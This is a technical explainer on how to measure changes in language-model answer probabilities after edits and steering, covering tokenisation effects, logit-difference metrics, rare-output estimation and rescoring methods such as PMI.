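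For " Rome", the correction should be small. The word "Romeo" begins with the same letters, but if " Romeo" has its own token, its canonical split does not begin with the token " Rome". Applying the correction carelessly is a bigger danger. Suppose that after " Rome", a model gives 0.75 to full stops and commas, 0.20 to tokens that begin with a space, 0.02 to the end of the text and 0.03 to endings that continue the word. After "of", it gives 0.99 to tokens that begin with a space and almost nothing to punctuation. If punctuation counts as the end of a word, a measured probability of 0.030 becomes 0.030 × 0.97 / 0.99 = 0.029. If only a space or the end of the text counts, it becomes 0.030 × 0.22 / 0.99 = 0.007, because "Rome." now counts as a different word. The paper leaves the definition of a word to the researcher, and for an answer at the end of a sentence, that choice matters more than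 the correction itself.

Some tokenisers mark the end of a word instead of its beginning. With those, multiplying the token probabilities gives the right probability for most words, but words at the end of a text or before punctuation may need a separate correction.

### A space at the end of the prompt

The error is much larger in the third row of the first table, where the prompt already contains the space. Vieira and colleagues demonstrate this in the 2024 paper with the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king". After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" is 5 × 10⁻⁷, about two million times lower, and greedy decoding continues with "ills of the world are seen".

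The proverb is the same, but the tokeniser has turned the final space into a separate token. In the training data, that token is rarely followed by "one", because the canonical split has a single token for " one". The extra space is therefore effectively evidence that the next word is not "one".

The same thing happens when a prompt stops in the middle of a word. Hayase and colleagues report, for example, that OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights assigns " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". The tokeniser splits "Hello wor" into "Hello" + " wor", and the model then assigns "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, which is 60 times lower even though the three added letters are correct. In Chinese and Japanese, which have no spaces between words, this can happen even when the prompt ends with a complete word.

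If the prompt template ends in a space, the probability of "Rome" can be close to zero both before and after a successful edit. Alternative splits and word endings would rarely change the measured probability of a common name by much, but a trailing space can make the measurement meaningless. A researcher can easily check for this problem by tokenising the prompt and answer together, then separately, and comparing the two lists of tokens. If the lists differ, the test is measuring a non-canonical split.

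A common repair, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed characters. This fixes the proverb, because removing the space lets the model choose " one". But it can fail when more than the last token needs to be removed. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Removing the "l" leaves " wor", and the model writes "worlwide".

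### From tokens to characters or bytes

A more thorough solution is to convert the model's token probabilities into probabilities for characters or bytes. To find the probability that a text begins with a certain string, Vieira and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of every token sequence that spells out the string and ends with the token that completes it. That last token may run past the end of the string, as " world" does for "Hello, worl". To get the probability of the next character, we repeat the calculation with that character added to the string and divide the result by the probability of the original string.

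The number of sequences is often very large. GPT-2 has 36,608 for "Hello, worl", but one of them, "Hello" + "," + " world", has 98.2% of the total probability. The program can therefore keep only the most probable sequences at each step. With Llama 3.1 8B, keeping more than about eight groups of sequences made little difference to the result, and at that setting the program processed about 27 bytes per second.

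Hayase and colleagues developed a faster method that keeps only canonical sequences. In byte-pair encoding, a sequence of tokens is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so the method can rule out most sequences quickly. For random pieces of text 100 characters long, it ran the model on an average of 0.72 more tokens than usual. They also cut 100,000 English documents at random points and had OLMo 2 predict the next character. The model was right 29.5% of the time with ordinary tokenisation, 71.6% with token healing, and 81.6% with the new method. The method solves the trailing-space problem, but it doesn't measure how much probability non-canonical splits have, because it leaves them out.

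With a conversion like this, the chain rule applies to characters, so the probability of " one" is the probability of a space times the probability of "one" after that space. If " one" has a probability of 0.98, "one" must have a probability of at least 0.98 after the space. A researcher could also compute the probability that the next characters are " Rome" followed by something other than a letter, which excludes longer words that begin with "Rome". This would still be the probability of one string, not of the whole answer class.

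### Token splits after an edit

None of these studies measured non-canonical splits in an edited model, so we can only infer how an edit affects them. An edit that optimises " Rome" normally targets the canonical tokens. It should therefore raise the canonical split's share of the string's probability, because any probability " Rome" gains comes partly from " R". Steering vectors made by subtraction have no such target, so their effect on token splits is harder to predict. With either method, problems are most likely when the answer is long or unfamiliar.

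Token splits in the prompt could also matter. ROME's key comes from the last token of the subject's name, so a prompt that splits "Eiffel Tower" differently might not fully trigger the edit. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that unedited models can usually handle unusual splits, at least in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found larger losses when they split prompts at random in 27 languages. Averaged over six sets of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of the score it had with canonical splits, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. These are task scores, not string probabilities, and they don't show whether an edit would still work if the prompt were split differently.

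For short answers, the missing measurement would take little compute. The string " Rome" has at most 16 splits, so a researcher could score all of them before and after an edit and see whether the canonical split's share of the string's probability had changed.

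## What does a rise from one small probability to another show?

An edit can raise a probability a great deal and still leave it small. Suppose that after the Eiffel Tower prompt, " Rome" had a probability of 0.0001 before an edit and has 0.01 now. The probability has risen a hundredfold, but only by about one percentage point, so the edit can look powerful or useless depending on which figure is used. The table gives three other measures of the same rise, assuming that " Paris" fell from 0.60 to 0.30 and that " Rome" rose from 900th to 9th place among all tokens.

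| Measure | Before | After | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 0.0001 | 0.01 | +0.0099 | How much more often will a sampled reply start with " Rome"? |
| Ratio | 0.0001 | 0.01 | × 100 | By what factor has " Rome" become more probable? |
| Log-odds | −9.2 | −4.6 | +4.6 | How far has " Rome" gained on all other tokens together? |
| Rank | 900th | 9th | 891 places | How many single tokens are more probable? |
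| Logit difference from " Paris" | −8.7 | −3.4 | +5.3 | How far has " Rome" gained on " Paris" alone? |

The log-odds of a token are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For small probabilities, they change almost exactly as much as log p, because 1 − p is close to one. Near certainty, the log-odds change much more than log p. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 also adds 4.6 to the log-odds, but it multiplies the probability by only 1.01.

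If an edit adds some amount to one token's logit and leaves the other logits alone, the token's log-odds rise by the same amount, but the change in its probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.0016 to about 0.012, a gain of about one percentage point, and a probability of 0.50 to about 0.88, a gain of about 38 points. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a similar example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and they prefer measures based on logits partly for this reason.

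The rank depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 could rank second if " Paris" has nearly all the rest, or as low as 99th if many tokens are slightly ahead of it.

### What the logit difference leaves out

The logit difference compares two tokens directly. Let S be the sum in the softmax formula, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / S. Then

log(pᵢ / pₖ) = log(exp(zᵢ) / S) − log(exp(zₖ) / S) = zᵢ − zₖ

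S cancels in the logit difference, so the other tokens don't affect it. If " Rome" has a probability of 0.72 and " Paris" has 0.24, the logit difference is 1.1. It is also 1.1 in a model that gives them 0.03 and 0.01, although that model names neither city in 96% of its continuations. The logit difference is therefore useful for finding out which city an edited model favours when the prompt seldom leads to a city, as in model (b), but it is a poor guide to how often a user will read "Rome".

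The logit difference can also rise because " Paris" has become less probable, which accounts for the extra 0.7 in the table. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to a model can have this effect. In an extreme case, an edit could wreck the model so badly that all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary become equally probable. The logit difference between " Rome" and " Paris" would then rise from −8.7 to 0, which looks like a large improvement, but the probability of " Rome" would have fallen from 0.0001 to 0.00002. Looking at the two log-probabilities separately would show that both had fallen.

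A single raw logit is harder to interpret because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The blog post *What does a language model model?* explains that training determines the probabilities but only partly determines the size of the logits.

### Evidence from activation patching

Researchers have compared these measures most closely for activation patching, a technique for finding which parts of a network produce an answer. They run a model on two similar prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They repeat the second run with one component's activations copied from the first and measure how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. The answer they hope to restore often starts with a very low probability, as the target of an edit does.

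*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can hide an effect. Zhang and Nanda gave a small version of GPT-2 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with " Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that make the right name less probable. In the altered run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads caused a fall of only 0.022, so it was not detected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither head was detected. Both heads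 were detected each time when the effect was measured by logit difference instead.

The choice of measure also affected where a fact seemed to be processed. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patches at the last token of a subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. When they altered the prompt differently, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two measures disagreed about which position mattered more.

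Zhang and Nanda's advice for locating components is to use the logit difference and generally avoid probability. The logit difference suits that purpose because it is unaffected by a component that makes all names more probable. Someone testing an edit, however, also needs to know whether the model will produce the answer.

Counting changed answers has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a large change in the probabilities. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which uses the same kind of sentence, the average logit difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. A patch that halved this difference would still leave the right name nearly six times as probable, so no answers would be counted as changed. Some studies, including *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), report both measures. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing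 several measures. They trust the logit difference most while exploring, but consider accuracy a good measure for confirming a result.

### More of the answer, or more of one wording?

All five measures in the first table describe the token " Rome", not the answer Rome. The probability of a surface form f is its class probability times its form share, P(C) × s(f). If we mark the values after the edit with a prime and take logarithms, the change splits into two parts:

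log[P′(f) / P(f)] = log[P′(C) / P(C)] + log[s′(f) / s(f)]

The first part is how much more probable the answer has become, and the second is how much the share of that probability on this wording has grown. Here are three invented cases.

| Probability of the string | Class probability | Form share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.36 (× 36) | 0.02 to 0.40 (× 20) | 0.50 to 0.90 (× 1.8) |
| 0.01 to 0.09 (× 9) | 0.10 to 0.10 (× 1) | 0.10 to 0.90 (× 9) |
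| 0.03 to 0.03 (× 1) | 0.04 to 0.63 (× 15.75) | 0.75 to 0.048 (÷ 15.75) |

In the first case, most of the rise comes from the class, which contributes 2.996 of the 3.584 log-ratio, while the wording contributes 0.588. In the second, the string becomes nine times as probable, but the model is no more likely to give the answer. The third case turns model (c) into model (a), but a researcher who looked up only " Rome" would see no change.

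A change of wording can explain only a limited rise, because a form share cannot exceed one. If " Rome" already had half of its answer's probability before the edit, rewording could at most double the probability of the string. If the string then became a hundred times as probable, the class must have become at least fifty times as probable. The limit is much higher for an unusual wording. In the example about North America, " U.S. of A." had a form share of 0.125%, so it could become up to 800 times as probable without any change in the answer's probability.

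The logit difference has the same weakness for both tokens it compares. If a model starts to write "the French capital" where it used to write "Paris", the logit difference between " Rome" and " Paris" rises even though the answer is the same.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with answer letters in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They steered four chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights on questions about whether some behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the letters A, B and C standing for these judgements. The steering vectors raised the log-probability of the target letter relative to that of the opposing letter by an average of 4.63 (after subtracting the effect of random vectors), which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about a hundred. They then kept the same vectors but reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and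 C normal. The old target letters still gained 3.00, while the letters that now had the target meanings lost 0.33. Much of the original gain was therefore tied to the letter rather than the judgement. On another set of questions, about social norms, the gain mostly followed the meaning instead.

### Likelihoods and generated text

An edit can change the probabilities substantially without changing the text a model writes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights towards short-sighted choices and gave it a choice between a new car now and a better one in a year. The reply began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the steered model continued with "latter option". At that point, "latter" and "immediate" both had a probability of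 0.39. Without steering, "latter" had 0.307, and "immediate" was not among the ten most probable tokens, the last of which had 0.004. Steering had therefore reduced the ratio of the two probabilities from at least 75 to about 1, although the text alone suggested that it had failed.

The same example shows why the probability of the original answer is not enough either. "Latter" also became more probable, because the probability of "option" fell from 0.387 to 0.03.

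Pres and colleagues also measured the likelihood of whole replies that did or did not match a behaviour. For short-sightedness, steering made both kinds of reply less likely, but the likelihood of the non-matching replies fell more. The steering would therefore have looked successful on a measure based only on the gap between the two, even though it made the desired replies less likely.

Steering strong enough to make the text incoherent can still look like a success on a measure such as the shift in logit difference. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), the highest steering strengths almost always produced this shift.

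*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared multiple-choice scores with free text for four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The multiple-choice score was the probability of the answer that matched a behaviour, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options added up to one. This score is another form of the logit difference between the two options, so it leaves out the probability of all other text.

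On new multiple-choice questions, steering moved this score in the intended direction by an average of 0.124. Raj then had the models answer 24 open-ended questions for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
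| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as the multiple-choice scores suggested. Refusal changed as intended only when Raj steered it down, and hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgements, but the results are a good reason to read a steered model's output before treating a better score as a change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open questions can lead to different conclusions.

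A change in probability needs context even when a study does not assess free text. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how much steering raised the probability of a target token. The average gain was 0.011 in the smallest of five Pythia models and 0.037 in the largest, a 3.4-fold increase. Even the larger gain is under four percentage points, and because it is an average, it could come from a few concepts that responded strongly. The number of concepts that Billa classed as steerable rose from 5 to 9 out of 23.

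### When a small probability becomes visible

Whether users ever see an answer with a probability of 0.01 depends on how the program picks tokens. Under greedy decoding, " Rome" still never appears after rising from 900th place to 9th. Many programs also truncate the distribution before they sample. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the eight tokens ahead of " Rome" have a total probability of 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90, " Rome" cannot be picked. Lowering the temperature, which divides all logits by a number below one, makes " Rome" less probable but doesn't exclude it. At a temperature of 0.5, " Rome" goes from 30 times less probable than " Paris" to 900 times less probable.

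If nothing removes the token, repeated use will expose it. The chance of at least one occurrence in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 hardly matters to one person who asks once, but over 1,000 tries it makes an unlikely output nearly certain to appear at least once. An edit meant to teach a fact has still failed if the model gives that fact a probability of only 1%. If the edit was meant to remove dangerous information, a remaining 1% chance of producing it may be the most important result.

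Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied edits of the second kind in *Leak@k*. They tested unlearning methods, which train a model to forget chosen material, and counted how often at least one of several sampled replies revealed the forgotten answer. On questions about authors, a Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained with an unlearning method called LoUK, revealed 4.9% of the answers with one sample per question and 60.2% with 128. With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.2, more samples made little difference because the truncation removed most of the less probable tokens.

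Some of these leaks may be lucky guesses. A model that had never trained on the material scored 16.9% with one sample and 62.2% with 128, so LoUK's result is no worse than that model's. The formula can also mislead when applied to an average. If every question had a 4.9% chance per try, 128 tries would reveal 99.8% of the answers. The actual 60.2% implies that the chance was much lower than average for many questions and higher for others.

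The formula also gives the number of samples needed to see a rare output. Setting the chance of at least one occurrence to 95% and solving for n gives

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, a researcher needs about 300 samples if its probability is 0.01 and 30,000 if it is 0.0001. If an answer doesn't appear in 300 samples, its probability could still be as high as about 1%. Measuring the probability with a standard error of 10% of the true value takes many more samples, about 100 / p, or a million at 0.0001. For one short string, the researcher can skip sampling and calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities. Sampling becomes necessary when an answer can take too many forms to list.

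### Estimating very rare outputs

Researchers have developed more efficient methods for events too rare for ordinary sampling, but not all of these methods estimate the same quantity. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a given token is the model's top choice across random inputs, not its probability after one prompt. If " Rome" had a probability of 0.01 after every input but was never the top choice, the quantity they estimate would be zero. If it were the top choice for one input in a million, that quantity would be 10⁻⁶, even though greedy decoding would produce " Rome" every time for that input.

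"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested small models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and its estimates were compared with correct values calculated from about 4.3 billion random inputs. One method was importance sampling, which Chirkova and colleagues used for token splits and which here favoured inputs likely to produce the token. Another split the model's final activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

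To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the two:

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

If the true probability is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0001, the loss is 94.4. If we swap the two numbers, the loss is 3.6. The squared error is about 0.0001 in both cases and is negligible for any mistake among probabilities below 10⁻⁵. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling sometimes gives when it finds no suitable input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the researcher decide how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their method often performed best when both errors counted about equally, while the method that recombines activations could perform best when underestimates were penalized much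 more, because it tends to overestimate.

Methods that keep the prompt fixed are closer to the test of an edit. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) both study completions of a single prompt. The second paper explains why the problem is hard. The ideal guide for a search would be the probability, at each point in a reply, that the event will still happen, but before the first token this is the number the researcher wants to estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's activations as a rough substitute for this probability. Its method starts many replies and regularly shifts computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to lead to the event. The method samples only from the original model and needs no extra training, and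 in the paper's tests on safety-related tasks it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

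## When can uncounted wordings reverse a comparison, and does rescoring help?

Many tests of an edit compare the probabilities of two strings, such as " Rome" and " Paris", and uncounted wordings can reverse the result. Suppose that in model (a), where " Rome" has a probability of 0.03, " Paris" has 0.10. The string " Paris" is then over three times as probable as " Rome", even though answers naming Rome in any wording are about five times as common as answers naming Paris.

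A researcher can deal with this by checking whether the uncounted wordings have enough probability to change the result, or by rescoring. Rescoring means adjusting each string's probability, usually for how common or how long the string is, before comparing the strings.

### How much could the uncounted wordings change?

Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out the first approach for multiple-choice questions in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They start with the probability mass on answer choices (PMA), which is the total probability of the exact strings on the list:

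PMA = Σ P(f)

The sum runs over the listed strings f, one for each answer. Surface form competition (SFC) is then the total probability of the answers' other wordings:

SFC = Σ [P(C) − P(f)]

where C is the answer class of f. Nobody can list every wording, so a researcher usually can't calculate SFC. But the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, so the other wordings can have at most what the listed strings leave over:

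0 ≤ SFC ≤ 1 − PMA

This holds only if no listed string begins with another, since PMA would otherwise count some text twice. Few questions had this problem in the tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. At most 24 of 1,140 questions in one test did, mostly because of numbers such as "2" and "200".

Now let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable strings on the list. The uncounted wordings cannot change which answer comes first if

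1 − PMA < p₁ − p₂

Suppose that, for the question about submerging oneself in water, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. PMA is then 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, the puddle's total would be 0.45, still less than 0.55.

The condition fails in a toy case from *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025). The question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the model's only other possible output is "puppy". The model assigns 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". The uncounted 0.3 is larger than the 0.1 gap between the options. Since a puppy is a dog, the correct answer has a total probability of 0.6, but "cat" is chosen because only "dog" is counted. If the third word had been "kitten", the condition would still have failed,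 but "cat" would have been the more probable answer with all wordings counted. So when the condition fails, the probabilities of the listed options aren't enough to determine which answer is more probable overall.

With only two answers on the list, PMA is p₁ + p₂, and the condition simplifies to p₁ > 0.5. A probability of 0.03 for " Rome" therefore can't prove that an edited model prefers Rome to Paris. If " Paris" has a probability above 0.5, the model must prefer Paris, because no number of other wordings could put Rome ahead.

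### The same limit for an edit

Wiegreffe and colleagues did not study edits. The extension below follows from their bound but is not theirs, and its numbers are invented.

Let t be the target string, such as " Rome", and o the original string, such as " Paris". The target's class probability is at least P(t) and at most 1 − P(o), which is P(t) plus all the probability that neither string accounts for. Likewise, the original answer's class probability is between P(o) and 1 − P(t). The table applies these limits to one unedited model and two possible results of editing it.

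| | P(t) | P(o) | Uncounted | Class probability of target | Class probability of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.99 |
| After, first result | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| After, second result | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.38 |

In the first result, the target string has become 30 times as probable and is now three times as probable as the original string. Yet the target answer may have become less probable, since its class probability could have fallen from 0.40 to 0.30. The original answer might also still be more probable than the target, by 0.70 to 0.30. In the second result, the target answer has certainly become more probable, because its class probability was at most 0.40 and is now at least 0.62. It is also certainly more probable than the original answer, which now has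 at most 0.38.

In general, the class probability is certain to rise if the target string's probability after the edit and the original string's probability before it add up to more than 1. The sum is 0.90 for the first result and 1.22 for the second. This condition is hard to meet when the original string had a low probability before the edit. GPT-2 XL gave the facts it had learned an average probability of 0.270, and at that level the target string's probability after the edit would have to exceed 0.730.

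These limits assume the worst case, in which every uncounted continuation expresses whichever answer would contradict the conclusion. A researcher can narrow them by finding uncounted continuations that name neither city. If these have a total probability of 0.45 in the first result, only 0.15 remains uncounted. Rome then has at least 0.30 and Paris at most 0.25, so Rome is certainly more probable than Paris. If continuations naming neither city also had a total probability of at least 0.11 before the edit, Rome had at most 0.29 then, so its probability certainly rose.

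### Three ways to rescore

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing a string's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short, generic one. For "The bar closed because", the generic prompt is just "because". The logarithm of this ratio is a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly two things are associated. They call this version domain-conditional PMI because the generic prompt still indicates what kind of text should follow. Without any prompt, their estimates of a string's probability varied wildly.

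Here is how it might work for the Eiffel Tower, with "in the city of" as the generic prompt and invented probabilities.

| Continuation | After the full prompt | After "in the city of" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| " Rome" | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |
| " seven hills" | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 30 |

The raw probabilities favour " Paris". The ratios favour " Rome", and they favour the rare nickname for Rome even more.

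Splitting each probability into a class probability and a form share shows when this removes the effect of wording. If x is the full prompt and d the generic one, then

P(f | x) / P(f | d) = [P(C | x) / P(C | d)] × [s(f | x) / s(f | d)]

If the string has the same form share after both prompts, the last factor is one and the wording no longer matters. The ratio then measures how much more probable the full prompt makes the answer, not how probable the answer is. In this example, the nickname's ratio is ten times that of " Rome", although both mean the same city, because the nickname's form share is ten times higher after the full prompt.

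The ratio can also be turned round. By Bayes' theorem,

P(f | x) / P(f) = P(x | f) / P(x)

and P(x) is the same for every option, so PMI ranks the options by how probable each one would make the question. In the toy case about barking, that would be the probability of "Who barks?" given "dog", which doesn't fall just because "puppy" is also a good answer. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this creates a different competition. An answer that fits many questions has to divide its probability among them, so PMI penalises popular answers.

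The second method, length normalisation, usually divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, characters or bytes. Long answers tend to have low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by tokens may work partly because it resembles PMI. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency, so a string's token count roughly indicates how rare the string is.

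The third method, contextual calibration, comes from a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. It replaces the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and measures the probability of each answer. *RBCorr* (2026) explains that the correction amounts to dividing each answer's original probability by its average probability after these empty inputs. Suppose a model labels film reviews and gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and "negative" 0.30 when the review is "N/A". If it then gives a real review 0.60 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative", the ratios are 0.86 and 1.33, so the corrected label is "negative".

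According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the method assumes that all labels should be equally probable when there is nothing to label. That is reasonable for film reviews but harder to defend for cities, because there is no reason to expect an unnamed building to be in Rome as often as in Paris.

When there are only two answers, every method that divides by a baseline leaves the log-ratio of their probabilities unchanged and moves the threshold that this log-ratio must exceed. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows this for contextual calibration, a form of PMI and three other corrections. In the table above, the log-ratio of " Rome" to " Paris" is −0.51. Paris wins with raw probabilities, where the threshold is 0, but Rome wins with PMI, where the threshold is log(0.01 / 0.04), or −1.39. The edited model's outputs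 are the same in both cases, so the choice of baseline decides the result.

### Gains and losses on GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared these methods on 16 sets of questions without changing the models or giving them worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of these sets for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights.

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
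|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 sets. It also did better than the published results for contextual calibration on four of the five sets where both were available. On ARC-Easy, however, it lowered the score by over ten points, and on HellaSwag it was almost 24 points worse than the average per token.

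Holtzman and colleagues have an explanation for each failure. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, such as one about ocean water that evaporates and condenses in the air. Such phrases are probable after almost any prompt, and PMI removes this advantage. In HellaSwag, the wrong options are often strange in themselves, so how natural a string is helps identify the right answer, and PMI removes that information.

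They also tested whether surface form competition explains the gains. COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, so they could remove the competition by reversing its questions, as with the bar that closed. They conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do worse than PMI, but their results support this only weakly. Averaged over eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, raw probabilities gave 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while PMI gave 74.8% on the originals. Removing the competition produced only about a quarter of the gain from PMI. They note that the reversed sentences may be less natural, which would hide some of the benefit.

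### Showing the model the choices

Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated some of these tests with six models, including the largest GPT-3 model, and got nearly the same result on OpenBookQA, a rise from 33.6% to 57.8%. They also tried a more direct remedy, putting the answer choices in the prompt to make other wordings less likely.

The next table gives their results for four of the models on MMLU, with one worked example in the prompt. In the first condition, the prompt gives the question but not the possible answers, and the researchers score the full text of each answer. In the second, the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the researchers score the letters. All numbers are percentages.

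| Model | Question only: PMA | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI | Choices shown: PMA | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 97.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 98.7 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4 | 34.2 | 39.9 | 99.4 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

Showing the choices raised PMA from a few per cent to almost 100% in every model. It also meant that uncounted wordings could not reverse most comparisons. With only the question in the prompt, no model met the condition 1 − PMA < p₁ − p₂ on more than 20% of questions in any test. With lettered choices and two worked examples, the three models trained to follow instructions met it on at least 95% of questions in all three tests.

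Accuracy did not always rise with PMA. Among models trained to follow instructions, FLAN-T5 gained about 20 points and text-davinci-003 about 18, but OPT, which had learned only to predict text, lost over six. Across prompts and numbers of worked examples, the rank correlation between PMA and accuracy on MMLU ranged from −0.84 for OPT and a smaller GPT-3 model to 1.00 for FLAN-T5. For OPT and the smaller GPT-3 model, the prompts that left the least probability on uncounted wordings tended to give the lowest accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues think these models may do best with a prompt that looks like ordinary text.

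PMI nearly always helped when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also showed the choices, PMI usually hurt the strongest models, by more than 12 points for text-davinci-003 in the table, though it made little difference to that model on OpenBookQA. The resulting advice is to use PMI without showing choices for models trained only to predict text, and to show lettered choices without PMI for models trained on instructions.

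A high PMA does not show that a model has used the question. When the researchers removed the question and left only the choices, the models still put an average of 67% of their probability on the choices in MMLU. Adding the question raised PMA by only about three points but accuracy by about 12. After an edit, a prompt that offers Rome and Paris as options can therefore keep uncounted wordings from distorting the comparison without making it a good test of the new fact.

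### Tests on newer models

The same pattern turned up in newer models. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared raw probabilities, PMI and two kinds of length normalisation on 15 base models, the largest being Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. PMI was the best method on OpenBookQA for all 15 models and on ARC-Easy for none. Dividing by the number of characters was best on HellaSwag for all 15. So the right correction seems to depend more on the questions than on the model, which is a problem for anyone who wants one rule for testing edits. *OLMES* recommends a fixed method for each test, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still used PMI for the three tests where *OLMES* recommends it.

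Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found signs that PMI becomes less useful as models grow. They tested 26 models with 2 billion weights and three with 7 to 9 billion at several stages of training. On one criterion, how clearly a method's scores stood out from those of random guessing, PMI won 66% of its comparisons with other methods for the small models but only 17% for the larger ones. Three larger models is a small sample, and they call the difference suggestive.

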